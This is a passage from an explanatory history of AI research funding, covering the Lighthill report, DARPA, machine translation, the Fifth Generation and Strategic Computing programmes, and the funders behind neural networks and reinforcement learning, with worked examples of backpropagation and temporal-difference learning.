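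Haigh, drawing on a 2020 study by the historian Jon Agar, writes that the Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill's report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI center in Britain. Agar's analysis also helps explain why the attack worked. AI researchers had blurred the line between narrow programs and general intelligence, which let them make large promises based on small results. A critic could then dismiss the promises by showing that the results didn't support them. Edinburgh reorganized its AI groups soon afterward, leaving Michie with a small unit of his own, but the university continued to do AI research.

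According to the usual account, Lighthill ended most British support for AI and made funders in other countries more skeptical. Haigh considers it unclear whether an attack on one controversial laboratory caused an international collapse, or how it could have. The council's decision at least shows that a public funder can commission independent advice to defend a choice it has already made, so the advice doesn't always cause the cut that follows.

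### DARPA's turn toward practical results

DARPA had begun to supervise AI more closely before Lighthill wrote his report. Lawrence Roberts, who took over IPTO in 1969, gave AI a formal program with its own budget line. This made it easier for officials and members of Congress to ask what they were funding, and some members questioned research on games such as chess. Researchers had to write more interim reports and show more tangible results.

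After the Lighthill report, the Defense Department set up a panel to assess DARPA's AI program. The panel included some of the field's major figures, yet it raised some of the same questions as Lighthill. Its findings helped inform George Heilmeier, a former research manager at the electronics company RCA who later became DARPA's director. The agency moved money from robotics to research with a defined military use. This hurt SRI, which had built Shakey and committed heavily to robots. In 1976 DARPA also let a large speech recognition program end without the second phase Roberts had intended.

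Accounts differ on how much Lighthill contributed to this shift. The National Research Council says his report played a large part, but it also quotes Saul Amarel, a leader in the field, as saying "it didn't affect this country". Amarel was probably too dismissive, given the Pentagon's panel, but Roberts's reforms and the Mansfield Amendment had already pushed DARPA in the same direction.

The council does not say how much money moved, but it says that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much". The main change for these laboratories was what they had to do to keep the money. SRI fared worse because it had specialized in an area that DARPA no longer favored.

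### Whether there was a first AI winter

Haigh argues that AI as a whole had no winter in the 1970s. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after the years usually described as the worst, it had 3,500. The ACM grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

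Other evidence also suggests that the field grew during the 1970s. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and American researchers founded a national association for AI in 1979. Haigh found that use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in Google's collection of digitized books stalled in the mid-1960s, supposedly a golden age for the field, and grew steadily through the 1970s.

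All of this measures interest rather than funding. A programmer could join SIGART out of curiosity, and a professor who had just lost a grant could remain a member. There is less evidence about funding. IPTO's typical budget in the 1970s was nearly 60 percent above its request for 1966, but consumer prices rose by about two-thirds between 1966 and 1975, so its real budget was probably flat. AI's share of that budget isn't known. The National Research Council's yearly totals for federal AI spending start only in 1984.

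The people who lost their funding describe much worse damage. Lehmann (1978), who had led the Texas translation project, wrote that after the ALPAC report "progress virtually ceased". Hutchins recalls that for years an interest in machine translation was "almost shameful". Perceptron research was also declining, for reasons that began earlier.

These accounts are compatible with Haigh's figures, because the losses fell on particular subjects and laboratories while AI was spreading to universities that had never had a large DARPA contract. Haigh acknowledges that researchers at the most visible centers may have suffered. Overall, the evidence fits a change in what funders were willing to pay for better than a general collapse. Machine translation did have a winter, but it started in 1966, eight years before the usual start date for the AI winter.

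### Where machine translation went

Federal agencies had great leverage over machine translation because they paid for most of the American research and nobody replaced them on the same scale. Hutchins estimates that the field was generally neglected in the United States for about ten years, and that government support took about twenty years to recover. ALPAC also influenced funders in Europe and the Soviet Union, where researchers lost support even though their governments' needs were quite different from Washington's.

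Work on machine translation continued where governments had a pressing need for translations. *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* (Hutchins, 2014) names Canada, France and Germany. Canada's policy of biculturalism created more demand than its translators could meet, and the European Community had to translate its decisions into all its members' languages. In 1976 Météo, a system developed at Montreal University, began translating Canadian weather reports, and the European Commission installed another system, Systran.

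Systran came partly from the American research that the agencies had stopped funding. Its developer, Peter Toma, had worked on the Georgetown project, which the CIA and the NSF supported, and left in 1962 to start a company. He based an early version of his system largely on Georgetown's. The US Air Force installed Systran in 1970, four years after ALPAC had told its sponsors not to expect useful machine translation. In 1978, the German company Siemens paid to revive the machine translation project at the University of Texas.

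The American agencies could end most machine translation research in the United States within a few years, but they couldn't stop it abroad or prevent a private developer from building on work they had already paid for. Although they were the dominant funders, after a decade of spending they still didn't have what they wanted, a system that could translate a Russian scientific paper well enough to use without an editor.

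## 1981 to 1993: the state programmes in Japan, the United States and Britain

In the early 1980s Japan, the United States and Britain each started a large public programme to build more capable computers, with AI among its main aims. ARPA had let most AI researchers choose their own problems in the 1960s, but in these programmes officials decided which kinds of machines and software they wanted. The American officials also set target speeds and dates. The AI work relied mainly on the symbolic approach, which dominated the field and had recently led to commercial sales.

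### Japan's Fifth Generation and Britain's Alvey program

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced plans for a "fifth generation" of computers in 1981, and the main project ran from 1982 to 1993. A new institute, ICOT, led it with researchers on loan from the country's computer manufacturers. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the cost as 54.15 billion yen, about $417 million, and the number of young engineers employed as around 100. The count of engineers excludes subcontractors, who had about 500 people working on the project in 1991.

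ICOT's *Aim of the Project* said the main job of future computers would be "logical inference using knowledgebases", and the institute chose logic programming as its core language. In logic programming, the programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for a proof, whereas in most languages the programmer writes instructions for the computer to follow in order. Suppose a program contains the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, and a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. Asked for Yumi's grandparents, the computer works backward from the question, much as the Logic Theorist did, and finds Ken, then Aiko. In a program with thousands of rules, many such steps can run at once, so ICOT built computers with many processors to share the search. It produced five models, one with 512 processors, according to the Information Processing Society of Japan's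 Computer Museum.

The machines worked, and ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project* describes them as the fastest in the world at processing symbols. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the project for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both hardware and software. He thought its economic impact so far was "probably close to zero", but considered this the wrong test for basic research. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that making Japanese industry more competitive was never the goal.

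This defense is only partly convincing. Shapiro (1992) reread an account he had written ten years earlier and found two aims in it. One was to refute the charge that Japan only exploited other countries' ideas, which fits the defense. The other was to develop systems suitable for "the major computer applications of the next decade", which the project clearly failed to do. *Report on FGCS Project*, another 1992 evaluation, raises the possibility that the project never won the manufacturers' real support, even though they had supplied staff and worked as subcontractors.

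Britain responded to Japan with the Alvey programme, named after John Alvey of British Telecom, who chaired the committee that proposed it. The programme started in 1983 with a five-year budget of £350 million, of which the government was to provide £200 million and companies the rest. AI, which officials called "intelligent knowledge-based systems", was one of its four areas, along with chips, software engineering and human-computer interaction. Ten years after the Lighthill report, AI was again a priority for public funding in Britain, though mainly to make British computer companies more competitive. Companies and universities worked together, but the industry did not recover. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the manufacturers that had worked on the Fifth Generation, bought most of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

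### DARPA's plan for Strategic Computing

The American program was called Strategic Computing. Its standard history is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), which DARPA commissioned but later withdrew its support for. Roland and Shiman never got full access to the agency's files, but they interviewed many of the people involved and found better documents in former employees' attics and garages.

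Robert Kahn, who ran IPTO, wanted to pay for better chips, parallel computers and AI software and see which applications became possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, wanted military applications that would pull the research along, partly because he had to sell the program to Congress. He also used Congress's worries about Japan. The plan that DARPA published in October 1983 had three applications:

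- For the Army, an autonomous land vehicle would travel 50 kilometers across country at up to 60 kilometers an hour, scout a target and report back.
- For the Air Force, a "pilot's associate" would help a pilot with navigation, tactics and the aircraft's systems.
- For the Navy, a battle management system would assess both sides' forces, suggest attacks and draft plans.

All three depended on technology that did not exist. The land vehicle would need an expert system with about 6,500 rules, performing 7,000 rule applications a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and performed 50 to 100 applications a second. The vehicle's vision system would have to run at least 10 billion instructions a second, compared with 30 million to 40 million on existing machines.

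DARPA got its forecasts largely from the people it would fund. Kahn asked experts, most of them already in the agency's research community, how far their fields could get in five or ten years with enough money. For the land vehicle, the program manager Clinton Kelly polled vision researchers, found their answers too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent". The researchers objected, and he settled for a schedule they still thought was too hard.

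DARPA committed $1 billion over ten years, about 60 percent of it to industry, according to the National Research Council. More than 20 of the 30 main contractors working on software or AI were established defense companies. DARPA's accounts, which Roland and Shiman obtained through a freedom of information request, show a total of $1,000,417,775.68 for fiscal years 1983 to 1993. The total was very close to the plan, but the money arrived late and unevenly. The program received $68.2 million in 1985, instead of the planned $95 million, and its budget peaked at $132 million in 1988. In its last years much of the money went to supercomputing for scientific problems, so the total overstates what DARPA spent on machine intelligence.

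### Federal spending on AI, 1984 to 1988

John Alic, reviewing the history in *Computer technology* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), complained that it did not show how the program compared with other federal funding for similar work. The National Research Council has published figures that help fill this gap for AI.

| Millions of dollars | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
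| All federal AI research | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| The same without Strategic Computing | 56.6 | 94.1 | 136 | 165 | 159 |
| Basic research | 44.1 | 63.1 | 81.5 | 85.5 | 86 |
| Applied research | 61.5 | 94 | 170.5 | 171.5 | 188 |
| Applied research without Strategic Computing | 12.5 | 31 | 54.5 | 79.5 | 73 |
| Defense Department share of basic research | 73% | 74% | 71% | 69% | 59% |
| Defense Department share of applied research | 92% | 91% | 94% | 94% | 95% |

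Federal AI funding nearly tripled in four years, even excluding Strategic Computing. Applied research grew fastest, and the Defense Department paid for almost all of it. The department's share of basic research funding fell because civilian agencies' spending was growing faster. Civilian spending on basic AI research rose from $12 million to $35 million, while DARPA's rose from $21.6 million to $44 million in 1987 and then fell to $36 million.

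The totals that include Strategic Computing probably exaggerate spending on AI. Subtracting the second row from the first gives $386 million for the program between 1985 and 1988. Roland and Shiman report budgets for the whole program that add up to about $419 million in those years, so the table's AI totals evidently include nearly all of it. But much of the money went to chips and parallel computers. In 1986, AI research apart from the military applications received only $19.8 million of the program's $116 million budget.

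### The market for expert systems and Lisp machines

While governments were drawing up these plans, companies were buying expert systems to preserve what skilled employees knew before they retired or lost their jobs. One of the best-known systems, XCON, came from Carnegie Mellon and selected the components for each computer that the Digital Equipment Corporation sold. Start-ups sold "shells", programs that applied whatever rules a customer supplied. Many were based on MYCIN with its medical rules removed. The National Research Council notes that in 1985 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment called expert systems "the first real commercial products" of about 25 years of AI research, but also found serious weaknesses in them.

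Most suppliers built a separate system for each client, which was slow and expensive. DARPA wanted a general tool for all its applications, and in 1984 it hired two small California companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to develop one. Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's developers, had helped to create both companies and had co-written a popular book warning that the United States would fall behind Japan. Teknowledge's first contract was for about $1.8 million and IntelliCorp's for about $1.3 million. Both companies produced useful prototypes, but neither delivered the general tool. DARPA's terms also made Teknowledge's product harder to sell. General Motors, a major investor in the company, insisted on software written in the widely used language C, but Teknowledge's second DARPA contract did not allow it to spend the money on converting its LISP program to C.

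Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for the Lisp language. Running Lisp took a lot of processing on an ordinary computer, which had to keep checking what type of data it was handling and reclaiming memory that programs no longer needed. Lisp machines had special hardware for these tasks. AI researchers at MIT designed the first ones, and several companies were formed to sell them.

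Engineering workstations, especially those from Sun Microsystems, soon destroyed this market. They were cheaper, and because engineers of all kinds bought them, their makers could spread the cost of each improvement over many more customers. Once workstations ran Lisp well enough and software companies had adapted their shells to them, few buyers needed a special machine. DARPA had supplied Lisp machines to its researchers just as the field was turning to workstations, although Roland and Shiman say it soon corrected the mistake. ICOT's computers, also specialized for symbolic reasoning, probably had the same disadvantage.

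Expert systems outlasted the machines. The Japanese company Sekisui estimated that one was saving it about $8 million a year, the Stanford University News Service reported in 1994. A review cited by the National Research Council put the North American market for expert systems at about $250 million in 1997, with more than 12,000 in use. They had become an ordinary business product, which disappointed investors who had expected a new industry.

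### DARPA's cuts and the second AI winter

The first big cuts to Strategic Computing came in 1986, when Congress was trying to reduce the federal deficit, and had little to do with AI's performance. DARPA's computing offices lost $75 million, almost a third of their budget. The parallel computing projects suffered most.

In September 1987 Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office. He believed that AI lacked the basic ideas it needed, and that neither more money nor harder work on existing methods would supply them. According to Roland and Shiman, he reduced the office's spending on AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. He was especially hard on expert systems. IntelliCorp's lead researcher recalled that Schwartz gave each contractor fifteen minutes to justify its funding. But Schwartz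 gave more money to speech recognition and to Carnegie Mellon's self-driving van, and he started a small program on neural networks.

Companies selling Lisp machines and researchers who depended on DARPA struggled in this period, which is often called the second AI winter. But federal figures, which end in 1988, show no general collapse in funding. DARPA cut basic research by $8 million that year, while civilian agencies increased their spending by $8.5 million. The United States granted about 100 AI-related patents in 1985 and more than 900 in 1996, an increase partly due to changes in the rules for patenting algorithms.

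### Results against the stated goals

DARPA paid the aerospace company Martin Marietta more than $13 million for the first phase of the land vehicle. In its November 1987 demonstration, the vehicle averaged 14 kilometers an hour on a road and steered around plastic trash cans. That beat the year's target but was far from crossing open country at 60 kilometers an hour. The vehicle had done better in one respect in a test that summer, when it planned and drove its own route around gullies and bushes. The Army had never shown much interest in the project, and one officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA canceled the project in April 1988.

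The project's design was partly to blame. Work on the vehicle began at the same time as the research that was supposed to make it possible, so Martin Marietta's engineers had to use existing methods to meet their demonstration dates. A visiting researcher from Carnegie Mellon said they were mostly "shopping" for techniques. Cooper had expected the applications to advance research, but the deadlines discouraged the engineers from trying anything new.

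The Navy's system did much better. The Navy helped set its requirements, and the developers tested early versions at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters with the officers who would use it. By 1987 the fleet routinely used one part of the system to monitor the readiness of its ships, and this part could do in 90 minutes what took the staff about 15 hours. DARPA canceled the pilot's associate before it was finished, but some of its components were useful. Roland and Shiman mention, without vouching for it, a claim that DART, a later program for planning military transport, contributed enough to the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI.

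They conclude that the program "failed for want of connection", because its parts never came together into the intelligent machines DARPA had promised. Alic thinks it would be misleading to call such a mixed program a failure, but he found few civilian products. Thinking Machines, whose parallel computers were the program's best-known hardware, sold 90 percent of them to federal agencies or defense contractors before it went bankrupt. Both judgments seem fair, since DARPA got several good components but not the machine intelligence it had used to justify the budget.

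Roland and Shiman compare the program with the Apollo spacecraft, a complex system that managers could plan because its components all existed or were within reach. The vehicle and the general expert system both needed discoveries that nobody could schedule. The Navy's system shows that a government can get what it asks for when most of the methods already exist and the future users take part.

### People, shared services and ALVINN

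Defenders of these programmes often point to the people the programmes trained. In 1988 DARPA estimated that Strategic Computing had contributed to 100 doctorates and 120 master's degrees, and its research had spread to 28 universities. *Report on FGCS Project* expected Japanese companies to draw heavily on the skills learned at ICOT once they began to build parallel systems. Some of these people would have found other funding, but the argument is still strong, because engineers can change fields when the technology they were hired to develop fails.

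Strategic Computing also supported MOSIS, a service that made chips from researchers' designs and put several designs on one silicon wafer to share the cost. This let university groups test their own chips without a factory. Roland and Shiman count this kind of infrastructure among the program's clearest successes.

The programmes contributed much less to the advances that today's AI depends on. Backpropagation, convolutional networks, reinforcement learning and long short-term memory all date from 1982 to 1997, and none was a goal of the Japanese, American or British programme. ICOT and DARPA were right that AI would need computers with many processors working at once. They expected those computers to apply rules, but today's largest AI systems use them to train and run neural networks.

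Strategic Computing did produce one neural network, ALVINN, which Dean Pomerleau developed at Carnegie Mellon and which steered the university's self-driving van. Its inputs were a 30-by-32-point video image, a coarser image from a laser range finder and a signal for whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings. These fed 29 units in the middle of the network, which fed 45 units for directions, from sharp left to sharp right, and one for the road's brightness. The van turned in the direction with the highest value.

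Pomerleau trained the network by backpropagation on 1,200 artificial pictures of roads, each labeled with the correct direction. *ALVINN* reports that the network then drove the van along a 400-meter path through woods on the campus at half a meter a second, slower than walking pace. The university's best conventional system had recently driven the same path twice as fast, but on a more powerful computer. The network's advantage was that it took only half an hour to train, while the conventional system had taken many months of programming and adjustment to reach a similar standard.

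Pomerleau's acknowledgements list three ONR contracts, an NSF grant, a DARPA contract that the Navy supervised and a Strategic Computing contract called "Road Following". A technical report, Pomerleau (1989), names ONR as the sponsoring organization. All the funders were public, and all but the NSF were military. Strategic Computing also supported the van and the development of the Warp, the parallel computer on which Pomerleau trained the network.

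Roland and Shiman say Strategic Computing had discounted neural networks. Carnegie Mellon kept using them after DARPA canceled Martin Marietta's vehicle. The university used DARPA money to convert an Army Humvee into a later test vehicle, which reached 62 miles an hour on the highway. The target in the 1983 plan was about 37 miles an hour, but across open country.

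## 1958 to 1997: who paid for neural networks and reinforcement learning

The learning methods behind today's AI came mostly from outside the large state programs, and no single funder paid for more than a few of them. Public bodies at least partly funded most of the advances below, and companies funded two. Many of the funders were interested in something other than AI, such as how sailors learn, how people see or how materials behave.

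| Advance | Direct funder | What the funder mainly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, 1958 | US Office of Naval Research (ONR) | Basic science |
| Neocognitron, 1980 | NHK, Japan's public broadcaster | Knowledge of human vision |
| Hopfield network, 1982 | NSF | Materials research |
| Early reinforcement learning, 1983 | US Air Force | Adaptive systems modeled on nerve cells |
| Boltzmann machine, 1985 | System Development Foundation | Speculative research on information |
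| Backpropagation paper, 1986 | ONR and System Development Foundation | Knowledge of human learning; speculative research |
| Convolutional network, 1989 | AT&T | Machines that read handwriting |
| TD-Gammon, 1992 | IBM | Industrial research on machine learning |
| Long short-term memory, 1997 | German Research Foundation | Basic science |

### The perceptron and the Navy

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, published his design for the perceptron in 1958. The Office of Naval Research (ONR) paid for it, and the ONR contract number is on the cover of the *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960). The Mark I filled a room. According to Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), it had 400 light sensors wired to 512 "association units" in a fixed and largely random pattern. These units fed eight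 response units through connections whose strengths the machine could change using small electric motors.

A response unit switched on if the weighted sum of its inputs reached a threshold. If the unit stayed off when it should have come on, the machine strengthened each connection that had carried a signal. If the unit came on when it should have stayed off, the machine weakened those connections. The change in each weight was η(t − o)v, where t is the correct output, o the actual output, v the input on that connection and η the size of the step. Rosenblatt proved that this rule would find a correct set of weights in a finite number of steps if one existed. Many tasks had no such set, because only one layer of connections could learn, and nobody had a reliable way to train more layers.

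Rosenblatt was short of money even before 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. The book, which proved limits on what one layer could do, is the usual explanation for the perceptron's decline. Marvin Denicoff, who managed AI funding at ONR, told Olazaran that the office could offer grants of $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. Rosenblatt asked ARPA and the NSF for large sums without success. Denicoff thought this was because Rosenblatt "wasn't offering a large pay-off" in practical uses. Another former ONR official considered a larger perceptron "pointless".

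Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell University, blamed the Mansfield Amendment of 1969. At a tribute after Rosenblatt's death in 1971, he said that Rosenblatt had once received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and that the money "melted like summer snow". That sum is much larger than Denicoff's figure, but O'Brien may have been counting Rosenblatt's other projects, which included experiments on memory in rats and a search for planets around other stars.

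Rosenblatt's last report to the Navy, Cornell University's *Final Summary Report on Contract Nonr 401-40*, covers 1959 to 1970 and names ONR as the main sponsor throughout. The NSF and, for one year, the National Institutes of Health also provided support, partly for the biological experiments. The dates make both explanations plausible. Rosenblatt's failure to find a large sponsor kept the work small during the 1960s, and the amendment may then have cost him much of his remaining funding. The book probably discouraged other researchers more than it cut Rosenblatt's own funding.

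The Navy still got good value for its money. The program produced 12 doctoral theses and Tobermory, a speech perceptron that could tell pairs of syllables apart, even from new speakers. Rosenblatt also persuaded Charles Rosen's group at SRI to build similar machines. The group later gave them up and built Shakey with ARPA's money.

### How backpropagation works

Researchers discovered more than once how to train neural networks with several layers, often while working on other problems. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described the underlying calculation in a 1970 master's thesis on how rounding errors build up in long computations. Paul Werbos used the same principle in a 1974 Harvard thesis on prediction in the social sciences, and later applied it to neural networks. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made the method popular with their 1986 paper *Learning representations by back-propagating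 errors*, in which they noted that David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently found variants of it.

A network with one input, one output unit and one "hidden" unit between them is enough to show one step. Each unit turns its total input x into an output of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the input is 1, the weight from the input to the hidden unit is 0.5, and the weight from the hidden unit to the output unit is 1. The hidden unit's output is then 1/(1 + e⁻⁰·⁵), or 0.622, and the final output is 1/(1 + e⁻⁰·⁶²²), or 0.651. If the right answer is 1, the error E, defined as half the square of the difference, is 0.061.

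The network now works backward to find how E would change if each quantity rose slightly.

| Quantity | Calculation | Effect on E |
|---|---|---|
| Total input to the output unit | (0.651 − 1) × 0.651 × (1 − 0.651) | −0.079 |
| Second weight | −0.079 × 0.622 | −0.049 |
| Total input to the hidden unit | −0.079 × 1 × 0.622 × (1 − 0.622) | −0.019 |
| First weight | −0.019 × 1 | −0.019 |

The negative numbers mean that raising either weight would lower the error. With a step size of 1, the first weight rises from 0.5 to 0.519 and the second from 1 to 1.049. The output improves from 0.651 to 0.659, and the network repeats the process. The perceptron had no equivalent of the third row. The training data don't specify what a hidden unit's output should be, so the network has to calculate the unit's share of the error from the units it feeds.

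Rumelhart and colleagues tested the method on two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. They trained a network on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, such as who Colin's aunt was, and it got the other four right. Some hidden units came to represent a person's nationality, generation or branch of the family, although the researchers had not labeled anyone by any of these.

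Many people found backpropagation, so no funder can claim that its discovery depended on their money. The 1986 paper's contribution was to show what the method could do, and the paper's funders deserve some credit for that.

### Grants for the study of the mind

Rumelhart and colleagues thanked two funders, ONR and the System Development Foundation. ONR funded Rumelhart's institute at the University of California, San Diego through its personnel and training research program. The same program paid for *Experiments on learning by back propagation* (Plaut, Nowlan and Hinton), a report from Carnegie Mellon, where Hinton then worked.

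The NSF had funded earlier work by David Rumelhart and James McClelland, psychologists at San Diego. Each received NSF grants in the late 1970s to study how people recognize letters, according to the Golden Goose Award, an American prize for federally funded research with unexpected benefits. People read a smudged letter more easily inside a familiar word, which theories in which people first identify each letter separately could not explain. Rumelhart and McClelland built a network that passed evidence in both directions between letters and words. The grants supported backpropagation indirectly, since this work started their collaboration and their interest in how such networks might learn.

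Geoffrey Hinton joined the group through a program at San Diego funded by the private Sloan Foundation. He had finished a doctorate in AI and left academic work when he saw the program advertised. It rejected him at first but later offered him a place, and he arrived in 1978.

Neither the NSF nor ONR was trying to build thinking machines with these grants. In Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine*, McClelland recalls that he "was never thinking about building an AI". The grants produced useful models of human thought but no theory of how the brain learns. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that their procedure was not a plausible model of learning in brains.

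### The System Development Foundation

The other funder of the 1986 paper was the System Development Foundation, a private foundation whose money had come largely from the Air Force. It grew out of the System Development Corporation, the software company that had been ARPA's first computing contractor. According to Stanford University Libraries' *System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.) Records*, the company was a tax-exempt nonprofit that received Air Force contracts without open competition until 1966. When the Air Force began to require bidding, the company's trustees asked to turn it into an ordinary business.

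The Air Force, the tax authorities and California's attorney general had reservations because public money had in effect paid to start the business. Under a compromise reached in 1969, the nonprofit became a foundation that owned most of a new commercial company, valued at $8 million. The foundation would pay the Treasury $4 million, sell its shares and give the proceeds to research in the company's old fields. The sale took 11 years. The trustees canceled the first public offering in December 1972, when the stock market fell after President Nixon resumed the bombing of Hanoi, and two later attempts failed. The computer maker Burroughs bought control in December 1980.

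The foundation funded more than $11 million of research in its first year and committed $25 million over the next five, according to *System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.)* (2016), its entry in the archival directory SNAC. The money was spread across eight fields, including robotics, neuroscience and computer music, and in the mid-1980s DARPA spent more each year on basic AI research alone. But the foundation was willing to take risks that larger funders avoided, and its trustees looked for important projects that seemed unlikely to find money elsewhere. They planned from the start to spend everything and close, which they did in 1988.

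Hinton learned of this policy from a phone call one night in the 1980s. The caller wanted to support research that probably wouldn't work, or at least "won't work for a long time", according to a Chronicle of Higher Education profile quoted in Slashdot's *The Believers*.

The grant to Hinton and his colleagues was therefore private direct funding, though the Air Force was an earlier source of the money. The foundation existed to return to the public some of what the public had paid the company, so the grant was not ordinary philanthropy. Government officials required the foundation to spend the money on research but played no part in choosing neural networks.

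### Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines

The physicist John Hopfield, who worked at both the California Institute of Technology and Bell Laboratories, brought many physicists into the field with a 1982 paper on memory. In his network each unit is on or off, and any two units influence each other equally. Each state of the network has an "energy", −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, where sᵢ and sⱼ are the states of two units and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. Whenever a unit switches to match the signals it receives, the energy falls, until the network settles into a state where no single switch would lower it further. Hopfield chose the weights so that the stored patterns were states of this kind. Given a damaged pattern, the network would usually settle into the complete one.

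He credited a grant from the NSF division that funds materials research. His work was related to that field because its mathematics resembled that of magnetic materials, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbors.

In 1985 David Ackley, Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski published the Boltzmann machine, which added hidden units and randomness to Hopfield's design. The randomness let the network escape shallow valleys, and training taught it which patterns were likely. They too thanked the System Development Foundation. Hinton thought so highly of the Boltzmann machine that he withdrew as an editor of the San Diego group's books on neural networks, which became standard works. He told the Golden Goose Award that withdrawing was "a big mistake".

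### A Japanese broadcaster, Bell Laboratories and the post office

An image recognition system has to recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture, a problem Hopfield's network did not solve. Kunihiko Fukushima worked on this problem at the research laboratories of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, which studied human sight and hearing for broadcasting purposes. His neocognitron of 1980 alternated two kinds of layers, an arrangement he took from studies of vision in cats. Units in the first kind detected a small feature, such as a corner, at every position. Units in the second kind responded if the feature appeared anywhere nearby, so a small shift made little difference. NHK funded the work in-house, separately from the Fifth Generation project. It paid Fukushima as an employee, and its money came from a fee that Japanese households paid to receive broadcasts.

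LeCun combined a similar design with backpropagation. He joined AT&T's Bell Laboratories in 1988, after a year with Hinton, who had moved to Canada. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights across the whole image, so a feature learned in one place can be detected anywhere. LeCun's 1989 network had about 64,000 connections but fewer than 10,000 different weights to learn. He and his colleagues trained it on 7,291 handwritten digits, mostly from zip codes on mail that passed through Buffalo. The network misread 5 percent of about 2,000 other digits.

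AT&T paid the researchers, so the direct funding was private. The US Postal Service and its contractors supplied the digits. This indirect government contribution was important because few other organizations had so many samples of ordinary people's handwriting.

In *Impacts from Investments*, the NSF credits "NSF-funded researchers at Bell Labs" with the breakthrough in reading handwritten numbers. LeCun and his colleagues thanked the Postal Service but named no NSF grant. Some of them may have had NSF money at other times, but that would be a weak reason to call this work NSF-funded. The NSF has a better claim to Hopfield's network and to Rumelhart and McClelland's early models, but it mentions neither.

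### Long short-term memory

Backpropagation worked badly on long sequences such as sentences because the signal shrank as it passed back through the network. In the worked example, it fell from 0.079 to 0.019 through one hidden unit. In a network that reads one word at a time, every word adds another such step. With a weight of 1, each step would multiply the signal by at most a quarter, so less than a millionth would remain after ten steps. The network would then learn almost nothing about how an early word affects a later one.

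Sepp Hochreiter analyzed this problem in his 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich. In 1997 he and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had moved from Munich to the IDSIA institute in Lugano, Switzerland, published a solution called long short-term memory (LSTM). They gave the network memory cells, each connected to itself with a fixed weight of 1, so the signal could pass back through many steps without shrinking. Other units, called gates, learned when to write to a cell and when to read from it.

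"Long Short-Term Memory" (1997) acknowledged a grant from the German Research Foundation, which distributes federal and state money to academic researchers. A Swiss National Science Foundation grant later supported the addition of a gate that lets a cell forget, which became a standard part of the design. Private money also contributed indirectly, because an Italian businessman's foundation had set up IDSIA, the Swiss lab where co-author Jürgen Schmidhuber worked, in 1988. American funders had paid for most of the earlier work on training networks but did not directly fund this work.

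### Reinforcement learning, from the Air Force to IBM

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, without being given the right answers. The hard part is working out which of many earlier actions led to a reward. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton began working on this in the late 1970s at the University of Massachusetts, in a project to test the ideas of Harry Klopf, an Air Force scientist. Klopf thought that individual nerve cells seek rewards much as whole animals do.

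In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson published a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. The only feedback was a signal when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of its track. One part chose which way to push the cart. Another learned to predict failure, so that the first could learn from each push before the pole fell. The three researchers credited the Air Force for support. The NSF describes Barto as "NSF-funded" but does not name a grant or a date, so NSF support is harder to connect to these early results.

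Sutton developed the prediction method further at GTE Laboratories, owned by a telephone company, and published it in 1988 as temporal-difference learning. V(s) is the program's estimate of the future reward from situation s. When an action brings a reward r and leads to situation s′, the program adds α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)] to V(s), where α sets the size of the step and γ makes later rewards count for less. The program therefore uses each prediction to correct the one before it, as Samuel's checkers program had done. GTE had practical reasons to employ Sutton. In January 1988 he gave a talk on using such learning in manufacturing, and GTE was installing a neural network to monitor a light bulb factory.

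Barto's group had also compared its methods with backpropagation, for example in Anderson (1986), a doctoral thesis on training hidden units. Gerald Tesauro of IBM combined the two approaches in TD-Gammon, a backgammon program he first described in 1992. A neural network estimated each side's chance of winning, temporal-difference learning supplied the corrections to those estimates, and backpropagation adjusted the network's weights. The program learned by playing against itself, and a later version came close to the best human players after about 1.5 million games.

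IBM paid for TD-Gammon, as it had paid for Samuel's program more than 30 years earlier. Unlike Samuel, Tesauro could use two published methods that public agencies had helped to pay for. Private companies supported Samuel, Tesauro and, during his years at GTE, Sutton, but they did not create reinforcement learning alone, because Sutton and Barto started in an Air Force project.

### DARPA's late arrival

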